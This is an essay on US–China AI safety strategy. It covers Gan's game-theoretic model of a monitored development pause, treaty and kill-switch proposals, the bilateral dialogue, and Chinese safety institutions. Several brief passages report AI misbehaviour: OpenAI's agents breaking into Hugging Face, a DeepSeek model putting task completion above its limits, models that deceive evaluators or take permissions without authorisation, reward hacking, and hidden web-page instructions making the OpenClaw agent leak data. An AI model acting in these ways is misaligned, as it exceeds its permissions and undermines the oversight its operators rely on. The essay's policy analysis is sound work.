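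The effect on Chinese developers is less clear. As of June 2025, CnAISDA represented China abroad and advised the government but did not test models. Its work had not led to rigorous safety evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Singer and colleagues suspect the government supported it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Some of the scientists were already worried before the foreign summits, so those meetings probably amplified Chinese concern rather than creating it.

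*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes spreading safety ideas deliberately. Sheehan, who works on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did, while officials and researchers exchanged warnings and methods for testing models. The exchanges would also show each side how well the other understands a risk. Officials can claim to take a danger seriously without meaning it, but several hours of technical discussion usually reveal whether their side has worked on the problem.

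Some safety techniques also raise capability. Someone who learns how to test whether a model can design a new pathogen may also learn how to build a model that can. Sheehan suggests that Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. Whether a 2 per cent gain is small depends on how capability is measured. On Epoch's index, 2 per cent of a score of 150 is three points, or about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. That would be at least a quarter of a US lead of six to ten months.

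The exchange could still be worthwhile. In the earlier example of misuse, attackers had access to an unprotected Chinese model for 54 months out of five years. If the model arrived two and a half months sooner, but with a safeguard that stopped a quarter of harmful requests and that attackers could not remove, they would get the equivalent of about 42 months. The exchange is harder to judge for loss of control, because the United States might have used the lost months for safety research.

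In Gan's two-country model, if both programmes stay dangerous until they finish, the chance of catastrophe is still 90 per cent when the leader slows down by using only 7.7 per cent of its compute for capability research and uses 25 per cent for safety. The chance falls to 35 per cent if the follower adopts half of what the leader learns about safety. An American researcher who publishes a safety method might therefore greatly reduce the risk from Chinese AI, if Chinese developers use the method.

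### Whether China is racing or following

Capabilities also spread. If China depends on diffusion as heavily as the follower in Gan's model, an American pause would slow both countries, although China would first absorb what American developers had already done. Once the follower had nothing left to copy, its own research would run at about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. That figure assumes a 12-month catch-up time and a fixed level of effort by the follower.

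If the United States slowed or stopped its frontier AI development, China's response would depend on why it follows. China might slow down too if it prefers to let others pay for expensive experiments, but it would try to take the lead if it follows only because it lacks chips.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen has argued, partly on the basis of the physicist Steve Hsu's impressions of a visit to China, that China is a fast follower by choice, content to copy what others have shown to work. However, in a podcast about his 2024 trip, Hsu said that investors and technologists in Beijing were quietly confident that China would not fall far behind in the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. They also described national plans for chips, data centres and electricity. Staying close behind is compatible with being a follower,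 but those plans would also help China to continue alone.

Official documents give Branwen more support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the initiative aims to get AI into everyday use, and its targets include deploying applications across 90 per cent of large parts of the economy within five years. The national five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer also finds no concerted government effort to pool the country's compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would need.

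*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) describes a growing number of influential people in China's media, universities and policy circles who doubt that AI will deliver even the economic benefits, and who worry about wasted investment and lost jobs. A government that hears such doubts from its own advisers is less likely to put all its resources into AGI.

Chinese companies are more ambitious, and they blame a lack of compute for being behind American ones. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) describes a Beijing summit in January 2026 where several leaders of Chinese AI companies discussed competition with the United States. Justin Lin, then technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years below 20 per cent. He called even that "very optimistic", according to Liu's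 *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful about the same period. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that speakers put American computing infrastructure at ten to a hundred times the size of China's, and that this gap forced their companies to concentrate on current projects.

When American executives called for a slowdown in September, some Chinese engineers were indignant. Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026) quotes Zhang Xuanming of the Qwen team, who argued that companies with resources can pause but companies still building their position cannot. Lin, who had by then left Alibaba, complained that Americans were telling the Chinese to slow down just as they tried to speed up. These objections suggest that the engineers were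 not content to follow.

The evidence suggests that Chinese companies follow mainly because they have to, and that the government has so far cared more about using AI than about reaching AGI first, though its priorities could change. Another Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) describes how Chinese AI policy moved from light regulation and heavy investment to a crackdown on technology companies in 2020, and links such changes to economic growth and to how confident China's leaders are in Chinese technology. An American pause might persuade Beijing that China could take the lead.

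It seems reasonable to put the chance that a year-long American pause would noticeably slow Chinese frontier progress before the year ended at 70 per cent. The chance that China would also stop without an agreement is much lower, perhaps 10 per cent. Both estimates should be lower if Beijing decides to pool compute for a single frontier project.

### Talk of a race

American companies have cited Chinese competition in arguments against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave the United States behind. Transformer gives many later examples. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan and used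 China to support every request, including weaker copyright limits on training data.

In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson also said that the United States could not impose a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge to China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times. The Chinese experts quoted in the article concluded that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China.

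Transformer also claims that talk of an AI race weakens people who argue for caution in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when Washington published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant told the meeting that this made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work with colleagues the article draws on, fears that talk of a race towards decisive advantage could become self-fulfilling.

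The evidence that companies have used the argument is convincing, and the article criticises groups supported by *Transformer*'s own main funder. It is harder to show that the argument decided any particular vote. The claim that American rhetoric made China race harder rests largely on reports from participants in such meetings. In 2017, before most of the speeches and advertisements the article describes, China set itself the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.

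The competition is also real, even if companies benefit from talking about it. In an article published in September 2026, China's minister of state security called AI the main field of technological competition and a new arena of great-power rivalry, according to The Insider's Russian report *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*. He complained specifically about American chip restrictions, which have probably influenced Chinese policy more than speeches have. Even Sheehan, who doubts that Beijing is committed to reaching AGI first, describes the two countries as rivals in an accelerating race.

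Amodei's September essay called for tighter chip controls as well as a slower pace of AI development, and the Chinese response shows that how a proposal is framed can affect how it is received. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering. But *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that officials and state media objected overwhelmingly to how Amodei and others talked about China and said little about pacing itself. Chinese technical and policy circles were sceptical of his motives and of whether the plan could work, but most did not reject the idea outright. In private conversations, some influential policy experts were interested in pacing as a response to frontier risks.

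China Daily, another state newspaper, accused the American companies of trying to slow China's progress. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, it also called for the two countries to cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone. A campaigner in Washington who presents a slowdown as a way to beat China may win votes in Congress but make it harder for a sympathetic expert in Beijing to support the same policy. Chip controls involve a similar trade-off because they give the United States more time for a pause but make the pause look like containment.

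Regulation in one country can also help advocates in the other. Sheehan notes that over four years China introduced the world's most extensive AI rules, including mandatory registration and testing of models, without dramatically slowing innovation. Most of the early rules were about controlling information, so Americans wouldn't want to copy them wholesale. But American advocates can cite them when someone says that American developers would be alone in facing regulation. Chinese advocates could cite an American testing law in the same way.

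### When both countries would keep a pause

Some restraint is possible only if both countries accept it. In Gan's model, both countries continue safety research during a joint pause. If the danger ends when either country finishes that research, a 12-month joint pause leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, only slightly lower than the 29 per cent when the leader pauses alone for as long. But a joint pause can last longer, and the chance falls to 7 per cent after 24 months and about 2 per cent after 36. If each programme instead stays dangerous until it finishes its own research, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79 per cent chance.

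Gan then asks whether the countries would keep such a pause voluntarily. He gives each of them a payoff that combines survival, control over advanced AI and the cost of development. The units are arbitrary:

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other keeps pausing | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

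Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 from a joint pause. Monitoring can make the pause last if it meets two conditions:

1. It must deter cheating. If one country detects a secret advance in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32 per cent.
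2. It must cost each country no more than the country gains from cooperating, which is 2.5 − 1.0, or 1.5.

Detection is timely only if it comes while the other country can still respond to a secret advance. If this response window lasts *w* months and inspectors would uncover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of timely detection is 1 − e^(−*mw*). It reaches 32 per cent when *m* = 0.383/*w*, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. In the example, monitoring costs each country 27*m* and neither will pay more than 1.5, which limits *m* to 1.5/27, or 0.056. At that rate, the window must be at least 6.9 months long for the chance to reach 32 per cent.

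At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months. A follower that began cheating a year into the pause would have more compute and would catch up sooner, even though the visible capability gap had not changed.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
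|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the payoff from cooperating drops to 1.0, no better than racing, so the agreement is no longer worthwhile. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and the agreement can last until month 25.5.

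The size of the lead affects how long an agreement can last in two ways. American superiority in chips gives an agreement more time, because a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too short for any agreement at the original monitoring cost. But if both countries expected the United States to end up with 55 per cent of the control over advanced AI instead of half, China would gain less by cooperating and have more reason to cheat, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8.

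Deterrence also falls well short of prevention. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even with perfect terms, both countries might race only because each expected the other to.

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The result also changes if the payoffs use the much higher risks from his two-country model. Racing would then be so dangerous at first that a country would rather keep waiting than restart, even if it caught the other cheating. Its threat to restart would not be credible until safety research had made racing less deadly, and an agreement would be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The most robust finding is that an agreement needs faster detection of cheating as time passes, unless the countries also limit the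 growth of compute.

### Plan A and a proposed treaty

The most detailed proposal for a joint slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A (a different plan from the Plan A in Greenblatt's classification). It describes a scenario that the project recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal that gives both countries time to make their systems safe without fear that the other will cut corners.

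During the pause, each country declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers may train models only in audited facilities and must make their research transparent. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, adds that each government would regulate its own companies while the others checked compliance. According to the summary, about 99 per cent of the compute used for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and the first monitoring hardware would cost less than 10 billion dollars.

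Plan A's pause would last 60 months, about three times as long as the agreement in Gan's example, so it would need cheaper monitoring, slower growth in compute or some other way to respond to cheating. Under Kokotajlo's plan, if the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the compute that the other had built since signing it, either through remote kill switches or because the data centres stood in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. A country that detected cheating late would have an option besides restarting its own research. But either government might fear that the other would use the switches first in a crisis over Taiwan.

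Hidden compute may be a bigger problem than the interview suggests. Kokotajlo argues that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects, but during a pause the open projects stand still. In Gan's model, a follower catches up with a halted leader in 12 months, even though the leader would need only 1.7 per cent of its own compute to match the follower's own research. A project with a small share of the world's chips might therefore make a lot of progress in five years, especially if open research gave it more to copy.

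*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), whose authors include Barnett and Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, proposes a treaty to stop dangerous advances until developers could make them safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model, and would enforce the limit by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, but people could still use today's useful AI.

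The ban on research addresses a weakness of limits on training alone, because better methods let a developer get more from the same number of chips. It is also the hardest part to verify, because a new training method can be written down in a notebook, and inspectors would have to judge which lines of research are dangerous without spreading them further.

### The US–China dialogue so far

The two governments are discussing more modest measures. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to establish an official dialogue on AI. In September the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported a plan for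 a direct line of communication.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims included the incident channel, the exchange of testing methods and "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on human involvement in military decisions. China's news agency Xinhua gave a broadly similar account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

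The military understanding has none of the mechanisms that Gan's agreement needs. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how it would work. An army could claim to comply by having an officer approve whatever the AI system recommended. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on such recommendations unless the two countries define which decisions humans must make.

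By early December, neither government had announced anything that would limit AI development. After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), but he also said he opposed any "globalist regulation". Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead, The Straits Times reported.

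The dialogue is closer to Sheehan's parallel approach than to Plan A, but it could still prevent harm. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese company's systems, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick warning might stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. Exchanges on testing could also produce methods that a later treaty would need. Sheehan warns against letting China trade safety measures for looser chip controls, because a government that adopts them only to win a concession is unlikely to carry them out well.

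### How much expertise an agreement needs

Before negotiating a stronger agreement, both governments would need specialists to define which training runs and research to limit, and to work out what inspectors could check without learning military or commercial secrets. Later, each government would need staff who could tell a real breach from a false alarm and advise on a response within days. In Gan's example, if a country takes one month to restart its programme after detecting a breach, the last date on which the agreement is worthwhile moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9.

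Foreign experts can supply only some of this knowledge. An American can explain how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but Chinese leaders will want their own people to say whether an American proposal is a trap. American officials likewise need colleagues who can read Chinese documents and judge whether a Chinese regulator has the power to carry out a promise. As a rough guess, serious negotiations would take several dozen such people on each side. Inspections would take many more, but governments could train most of the inspectors after agreeing in principle.

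Because an agreement needs both sides to be ready, an additional specialist may help more in the country that is less prepared. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States has the necessary expertise when an opportunity arises, and a 20 per cent chance that China does. If the two are independent, there is a 12 per cent chance that both are ready. Raising the American chance by 10 points would increase that to 14 per cent, while raising the Chinese chance by 10 points would increase it to 18 per cent. For someone whose only aim was to prepare for an agreement, China would be the better place to work unless the same improvement took more than three times as much effort there.

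## What more work can achieve in the United States and in China

Expertise on AI risk may be scarcer in China than in the United States, but that matters only to someone who can supply it there. The fourth premise of the case for concentrating on the leader is that one more researcher or one more million dollars would remove at least as large a share of the risk from American systems as from Chinese ones. That depends on how much effort each country already gets and on what stops people from adding more.

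### People and money

80,000 Hours guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance, and that fewer than a tenth of them were trying to improve coordination between China and the West. Multiplying these guesses gives fewer than 100 people, which is the source of the usual figure of around 100 for 2021. 80,000 Hours also guessed that there were a few hundred full-time technical safety researchers. These numbers are five years old, and both fields have grown since.

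Counts of research papers give a more recent comparison. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety, a large share of them from 11 research groups. In *Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast about his two-week visit in July, Nathan Labenz reported that Concordia's database had 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. He guessed that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month.

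If each Chinese paper had five authors and each author contributed to three papers a year, 55 papers a month would involve about 1,100 people. Most of them would be professors and students who also work on other subjects, so the full-time equivalent might be a few hundred.

Labenz found that many of the Chinese papers closely match earlier Western ones, for example on models that behave differently when they detect a test. Such a paper may add little new knowledge, but writing it trains someone who can test Chinese models and explain the results to Chinese officials. An agreement between the two governments would need such people.

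The difference in funding is much larger. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* estimates that Western philanthropists give 250 to 600 million dollars a year to AI safety, and forecasts well over 1 billion in 2027. Independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money". China has 539 billionaires, and one or two of them could fund a sizeable field. But Chinese charities received only about 21 billion dollars in donations in 2023, compared with 557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77 per cent of the Chinese total, whereas individuals gave 67 per cent of the American total. Labenz traces nearly all of Western AI safety to small groups that persuaded a rich patron to back an unpopular idea, and China has few such patrons.

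American funding for AI safety may soon grow much faster. Alexander Berger, who runs the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly 40 billion dollars a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares (reported in Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). That total covers every cause, but if just one dollar in 40 went to AI safety, the field would gain another 1 billion dollars a year.

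A funder's total budget is a poor guide to what it spends on AI. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, gave away more than $600 million in fiscal 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, but the largest share of their giving to date has gone to global health.

If the new wealth arrives, an extra million dollars will achieve less in the United States, and an extra capable researcher will achieve more because someone will be able to pay them. Mowshowitz, who has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, recalls in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021. In 2025, many good organisations were growing beyond the fund's ability to support them, so money had become the tighter limit.

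Much of that wealth could also be lost. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the frontier companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted relayed Claude's estimate of 10 per cent but would have guessed higher. Anthropic has since listed its shares, but Chen suspects that several major funders have much of their wealth in AI. An organisation that hires because AI share prices are high could lose its income in the same month as its competitors. But a crash would probably mean slower AI progress, which would make safety work less urgent.

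### Chinese policy and the two meanings of safety

Chinese officials now write about catastrophic risks in some detail, but they require developers to do little about them. The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, guided the project, and two organisations under it published version 2.0 in September 2025. One of them, a committee called TC260, writes many of China's technical standards for AI. The framework is not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment thinks it could preview future standards and perhaps regulations.

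TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework in September 2026. It covers models that take permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators or hide what they can do, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). American frontier developers worry about the same behaviour. However, the framework creates no mandatory duties for developers whose models reach a given level of capability.

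China's national emergency plan has covered AI since 2025. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for early-warning and emergency response systems and for measures "to forestall loss of control" (*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compiled the statements in that paper to show that China would cooperate, so it left out discouraging ones.

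Chinese policy can also be hard to interpret because the word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for political control as well as for accidents. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that technical standards for generative AI treat departures from the Communist Party's account of events as a security risk. When the group asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 to evaluate Xi Jinping, or to explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989, the model avoided answering. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies.

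In a commentary on framework 2.0, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory combined the two purposes, writing that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, according to China Daily. A count of Chinese "AI safety" rules would therefore greatly overstate the work on catastrophe. China's first national standards on AI security, for example, deal with current harms, not frontier risks, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* explains.

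Chinese officials could use their system for controlling content to reduce catastrophic risk as well. They already review AI services before launch and keep a registry of approved ones. To check for help with biological weapons at the same stage, they would need new tests and people able to run them, but they already have an office that does the reviews, and companies take it seriously. American regulators have no equivalent review. However, the Chinese review covers only services offered to the public, so it could miss a model that a company uses only for its own research.

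### Institutions in China

The Chinese state runs or backs the country's largest safety institutions, and none of them works mainly on safety. The Shanghai laboratory comes closest. It produces about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database, but it also builds the InternLM models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argues that safety and capability should rise at the same rate, which he calls the 45-degree line. He also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards, which ChinaTalk considers arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China.

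The working group is new, and its standards will show whether the framework's concerns affect developers. In spring 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* noted that TC260 had not yet updated its list of planned standards to match framework 2.0. TC260 has since proposed eight standards for AI agents, six of them for the next year or two. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* finds that the proposals mostly concern problems such as data leaks, though they include limits on how independently an agent may act.

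The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, tests AI models. It added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026, and companies can register for its assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, has no staff or budget of its own. ChinaTalk describes it as a network of people who already work at universities and state bodies.

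In China, universities do much of what nonprofits do in the West. In July 2026 Tsinghua University in Beijing opened an AI safety hub modelled on Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, which give researchers a shared place to work. Its founders want to send students abroad and bring foreign researchers in. ChinaTalk argues that a field run by the state and universities has less room for a young researcher who wants to spend years on a question no official considers important. China may therefore be slower to notice a new danger but faster to spread a method once an official committee has accepted it.

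### What Chinese developers publish

The American research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety test results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found results for 31, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of those had results by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for dangerous cyber, biological and loss-of-control capabilities.

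The figure of 3.6 per cent understates disclosure for the models that matter most, because SemiAnalysis did not count a flagship model's results towards its other sizes and versions. A company that released 20 versions and published thorough tests of one would score 5 per cent. SemiAnalysis also gave no figure for American developers and warned that companies may test in private. Labenz counted companies instead of releases and says that five out of ten publish safety evaluations.

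Companies differ in what they disclose. DeepSeek says it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but outsiders can't learn from a general description how a particular model performed. Zhipu published a list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3 and later took it down. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Zhipu now says it will publish future findings through state databases. Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper in June arguing that models will inevitably find ways to score well without doing the task as intended.

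Recent issues of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* also report a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of GLM-5.3 and steps by Moonshot to curb Kimi's use in cyber attacks. These changes suggest that developers respond to pressure, though it's hard to tell whether the pressure came from regulators, customers or foreign criticism.

Concordia's independent ratings compare 47 frontier models on capability and safety in five areas, including biology and loss of control. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic do best. Labenz, whose podcast Anthropic sponsors, says most of the gap between American and Chinese models disappears when those two companies are excluded. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests how easily users can get past safeguards, finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards are the hardest to get past, Google's and xAI's are easier, and those on Chinese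 models are easier still.

Fangcun AI, a Chinese AI safety company, found that DeepSeek's version 4.1 was much safer than earlier DeepSeek models and nearly as safe as the leading closed models in several areas, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. But the model sometimes put finishing a task ahead of the limits it had been given. Fangcun has an interest in showing that such tests are useful, and the Global Times is a state newspaper.

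Extra work can achieve more where safeguards are poor, because adopting a known method takes less effort than inventing one. This favors working in China, but American developers with weaker safeguards offer the same opportunity to people who face fewer barriers in the United States.

Open-weight models limit the advantage further, because training a model to refuse more requests does little against an attacker who can remove its refusals. Removing dangerous abilities before releasing the weights would do more. At an event in Shanghai in July, Labenz saw Chinese researchers present a way to confine dangerous abilities to parts of a model that a developer could then delete. He could not find a published paper, so it is too early to know whether the method works.

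### Barriers to foreign money and staff

China's Overseas NGO Law, passed in 2016 and in force since January 2017, requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. According to research by Shawn Shieh on the law's effects, cited by ChinaTalk, many Chinese nonprofits that had received 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad were receiving that proportion from Chinese sources within a few years. The Charity Law, also passed in 2016, places charitable work under the Communist Party's leadership.

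In China, the law that keeps money out of the field also prevents foreign donors from taking the good opportunities that an unfunded field normally offers. ChinaTalk doubts that Beijing would allow large foreign grants even if it fully accepted the case for reducing AI risk. 80,000 Hours says that often only citizens can fund charities, research and scholarships in China.

Foreigners can still reach Chinese experts outside China. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a steering committee that includes the Western computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell alongside Zhou, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. A donor can pay for a meeting in Singapore without sending a grant to China. Public writing from the United States can also reach Chinese readers. Labenz learned of a large Chinese technology company that uses an AI agent to produce a daily report on American discussions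 of AI safety. He knew of little comparable American attention to Chinese discussions, and he found no English-language coverage of the opening of Tsinghua's hub.

Language also limits who can work in China. According to 80,000 Hours, an English speaker needs about 18 months of full-time study to learn to speak Chinese, and much longer to learn to write it. Someone who began in December 2026 would be able to speak it around the middle of 2028, the year by which Anthropic expects transformative AI. Working in China is therefore a realistic way to have influence in the next two years only for people who already know the language. It is more realistic for students who expect to have most of their influence in the 2030s.

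Citizenship matters most for work close to the Chinese government, including research at most think tanks and university policy departments. Technical jobs are more open to foreigners, and a visa introduced in October 2025 lets foreign scientists and engineers stay longer. But spending time in China can make it harder to get an American security clearance, and so can working for a company under US trade restrictions, such as Zhipu or Huawei. Chinese citizens face a milder version of this problem, since studying abroad for more than six months may disqualify them from some public jobs, such as police posts.

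Clumsy work can also do harm. Suppose, for illustration, that an approach to a Chinese ministry has a 5 per cent chance of offending officials so badly that 20 other people lose their access. The expected loss is one person's whole contribution, so the approach is worthwhile only if it would achieve more than that. Risks like this are why 80,000 Hours urges people to consult others before acting. The risk of speeding up AI development is easier to judge because it depends on the job. A safety researcher who mainly makes a company's model more reliable for customers may help the company sell that model and fund the next one.

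### Openings and obstacles in the United States

American developers give outsiders unusual access. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Stan reports that Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, depends on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. This means a donor had already paid for the expertise OpenAI needed. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, so demand for people who can do this work should grow.

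The White House accord of September 2026 may add to that demand because it provides for audits. Outsiders could help turn its general promises into audit tests that a company can fail. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can leave when the promises become inconvenient.

People can also influence AI policy by working on state laws. *AI Governance Handbook* lists binding AI laws in California, Colorado and Texas. California's SB 53 is the most relevant to catastrophes because it makes large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its history also shows the power of industry lobbying. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047 in 2024, after companies had campaigned against it, and signed SB 53 a year later. A state legislator usually has few expert staff, so one knowledgeable adviser can make a large difference to a bill.

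The federal government is the largest obstacle. An executive order of December 2025 targeted state laws that the administration considers an obstruction to national AI policy, and Trump has since refused a slowdown. The order cannot overturn a state law by itself, but a court or Congress could. People who work on state laws therefore risk losing what they have won, although companies that have already built a reporting system may keep using it.

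Crowding is less of an obstacle than the difference in funding suggests. The applications Mowshowitz saw became stronger between 2021 and 2025, whereas they would have become weaker if American organisations had run out of good ideas. That evidence predates the new wealth, and an extra $1 billion a year could at least double the field's income. Experienced managers and researchers take years to train, so salaries may rise faster than the amount of useful work.

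The money could also make outside scrutiny less independent. Stan points out that as AI fortunes pay for more outside evaluation, the budget for that evaluation depends more on the value of the companies being evaluated. A critic whose donor owns Anthropic shares may still be honest, but others have a reason to doubt the results. Donors without AI holdings could therefore be especially useful in the United States, even if they give less.

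### Whether Beijing could act faster

A common argument for working on China is that its government could impose safety rules quickly once it believed in them. The best evidence is from 2023, when Chinese companies with models comparable to early ChatGPT could not launch them for about six months while officials wrote standards, according to Labenz. The Cyberspace Administration is now in contact with companies weekly and sometimes daily.

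Officials also reacted quickly to OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, in 2026. China's cybersecurity emergency team warned in mid-March that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users, which passed 1 million views on one social network, Concordia AI reports.

Both cases involved products for the public. In 2023 officials delayed launches but not research, and one of their main concerns was what chatbots might say about politics. Delays also risked less economic harm then, because few Chinese companies depended on AI for their income. Labenz thinks the authorities could remove a dangerous open model inside China by pressuring cloud providers and checking electricity use to look for unregistered computing, but they could do nothing about copies abroad.

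China has been slower to make AI law, and Beijing has shown no hurry to pass a general one. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that the Cyberspace Administration has preferred annual updates of the framework to new binding rules, and that academic debate seems to have had limited influence on policy. This suggests that helping professors write better papers would do little to change Chinese policy.

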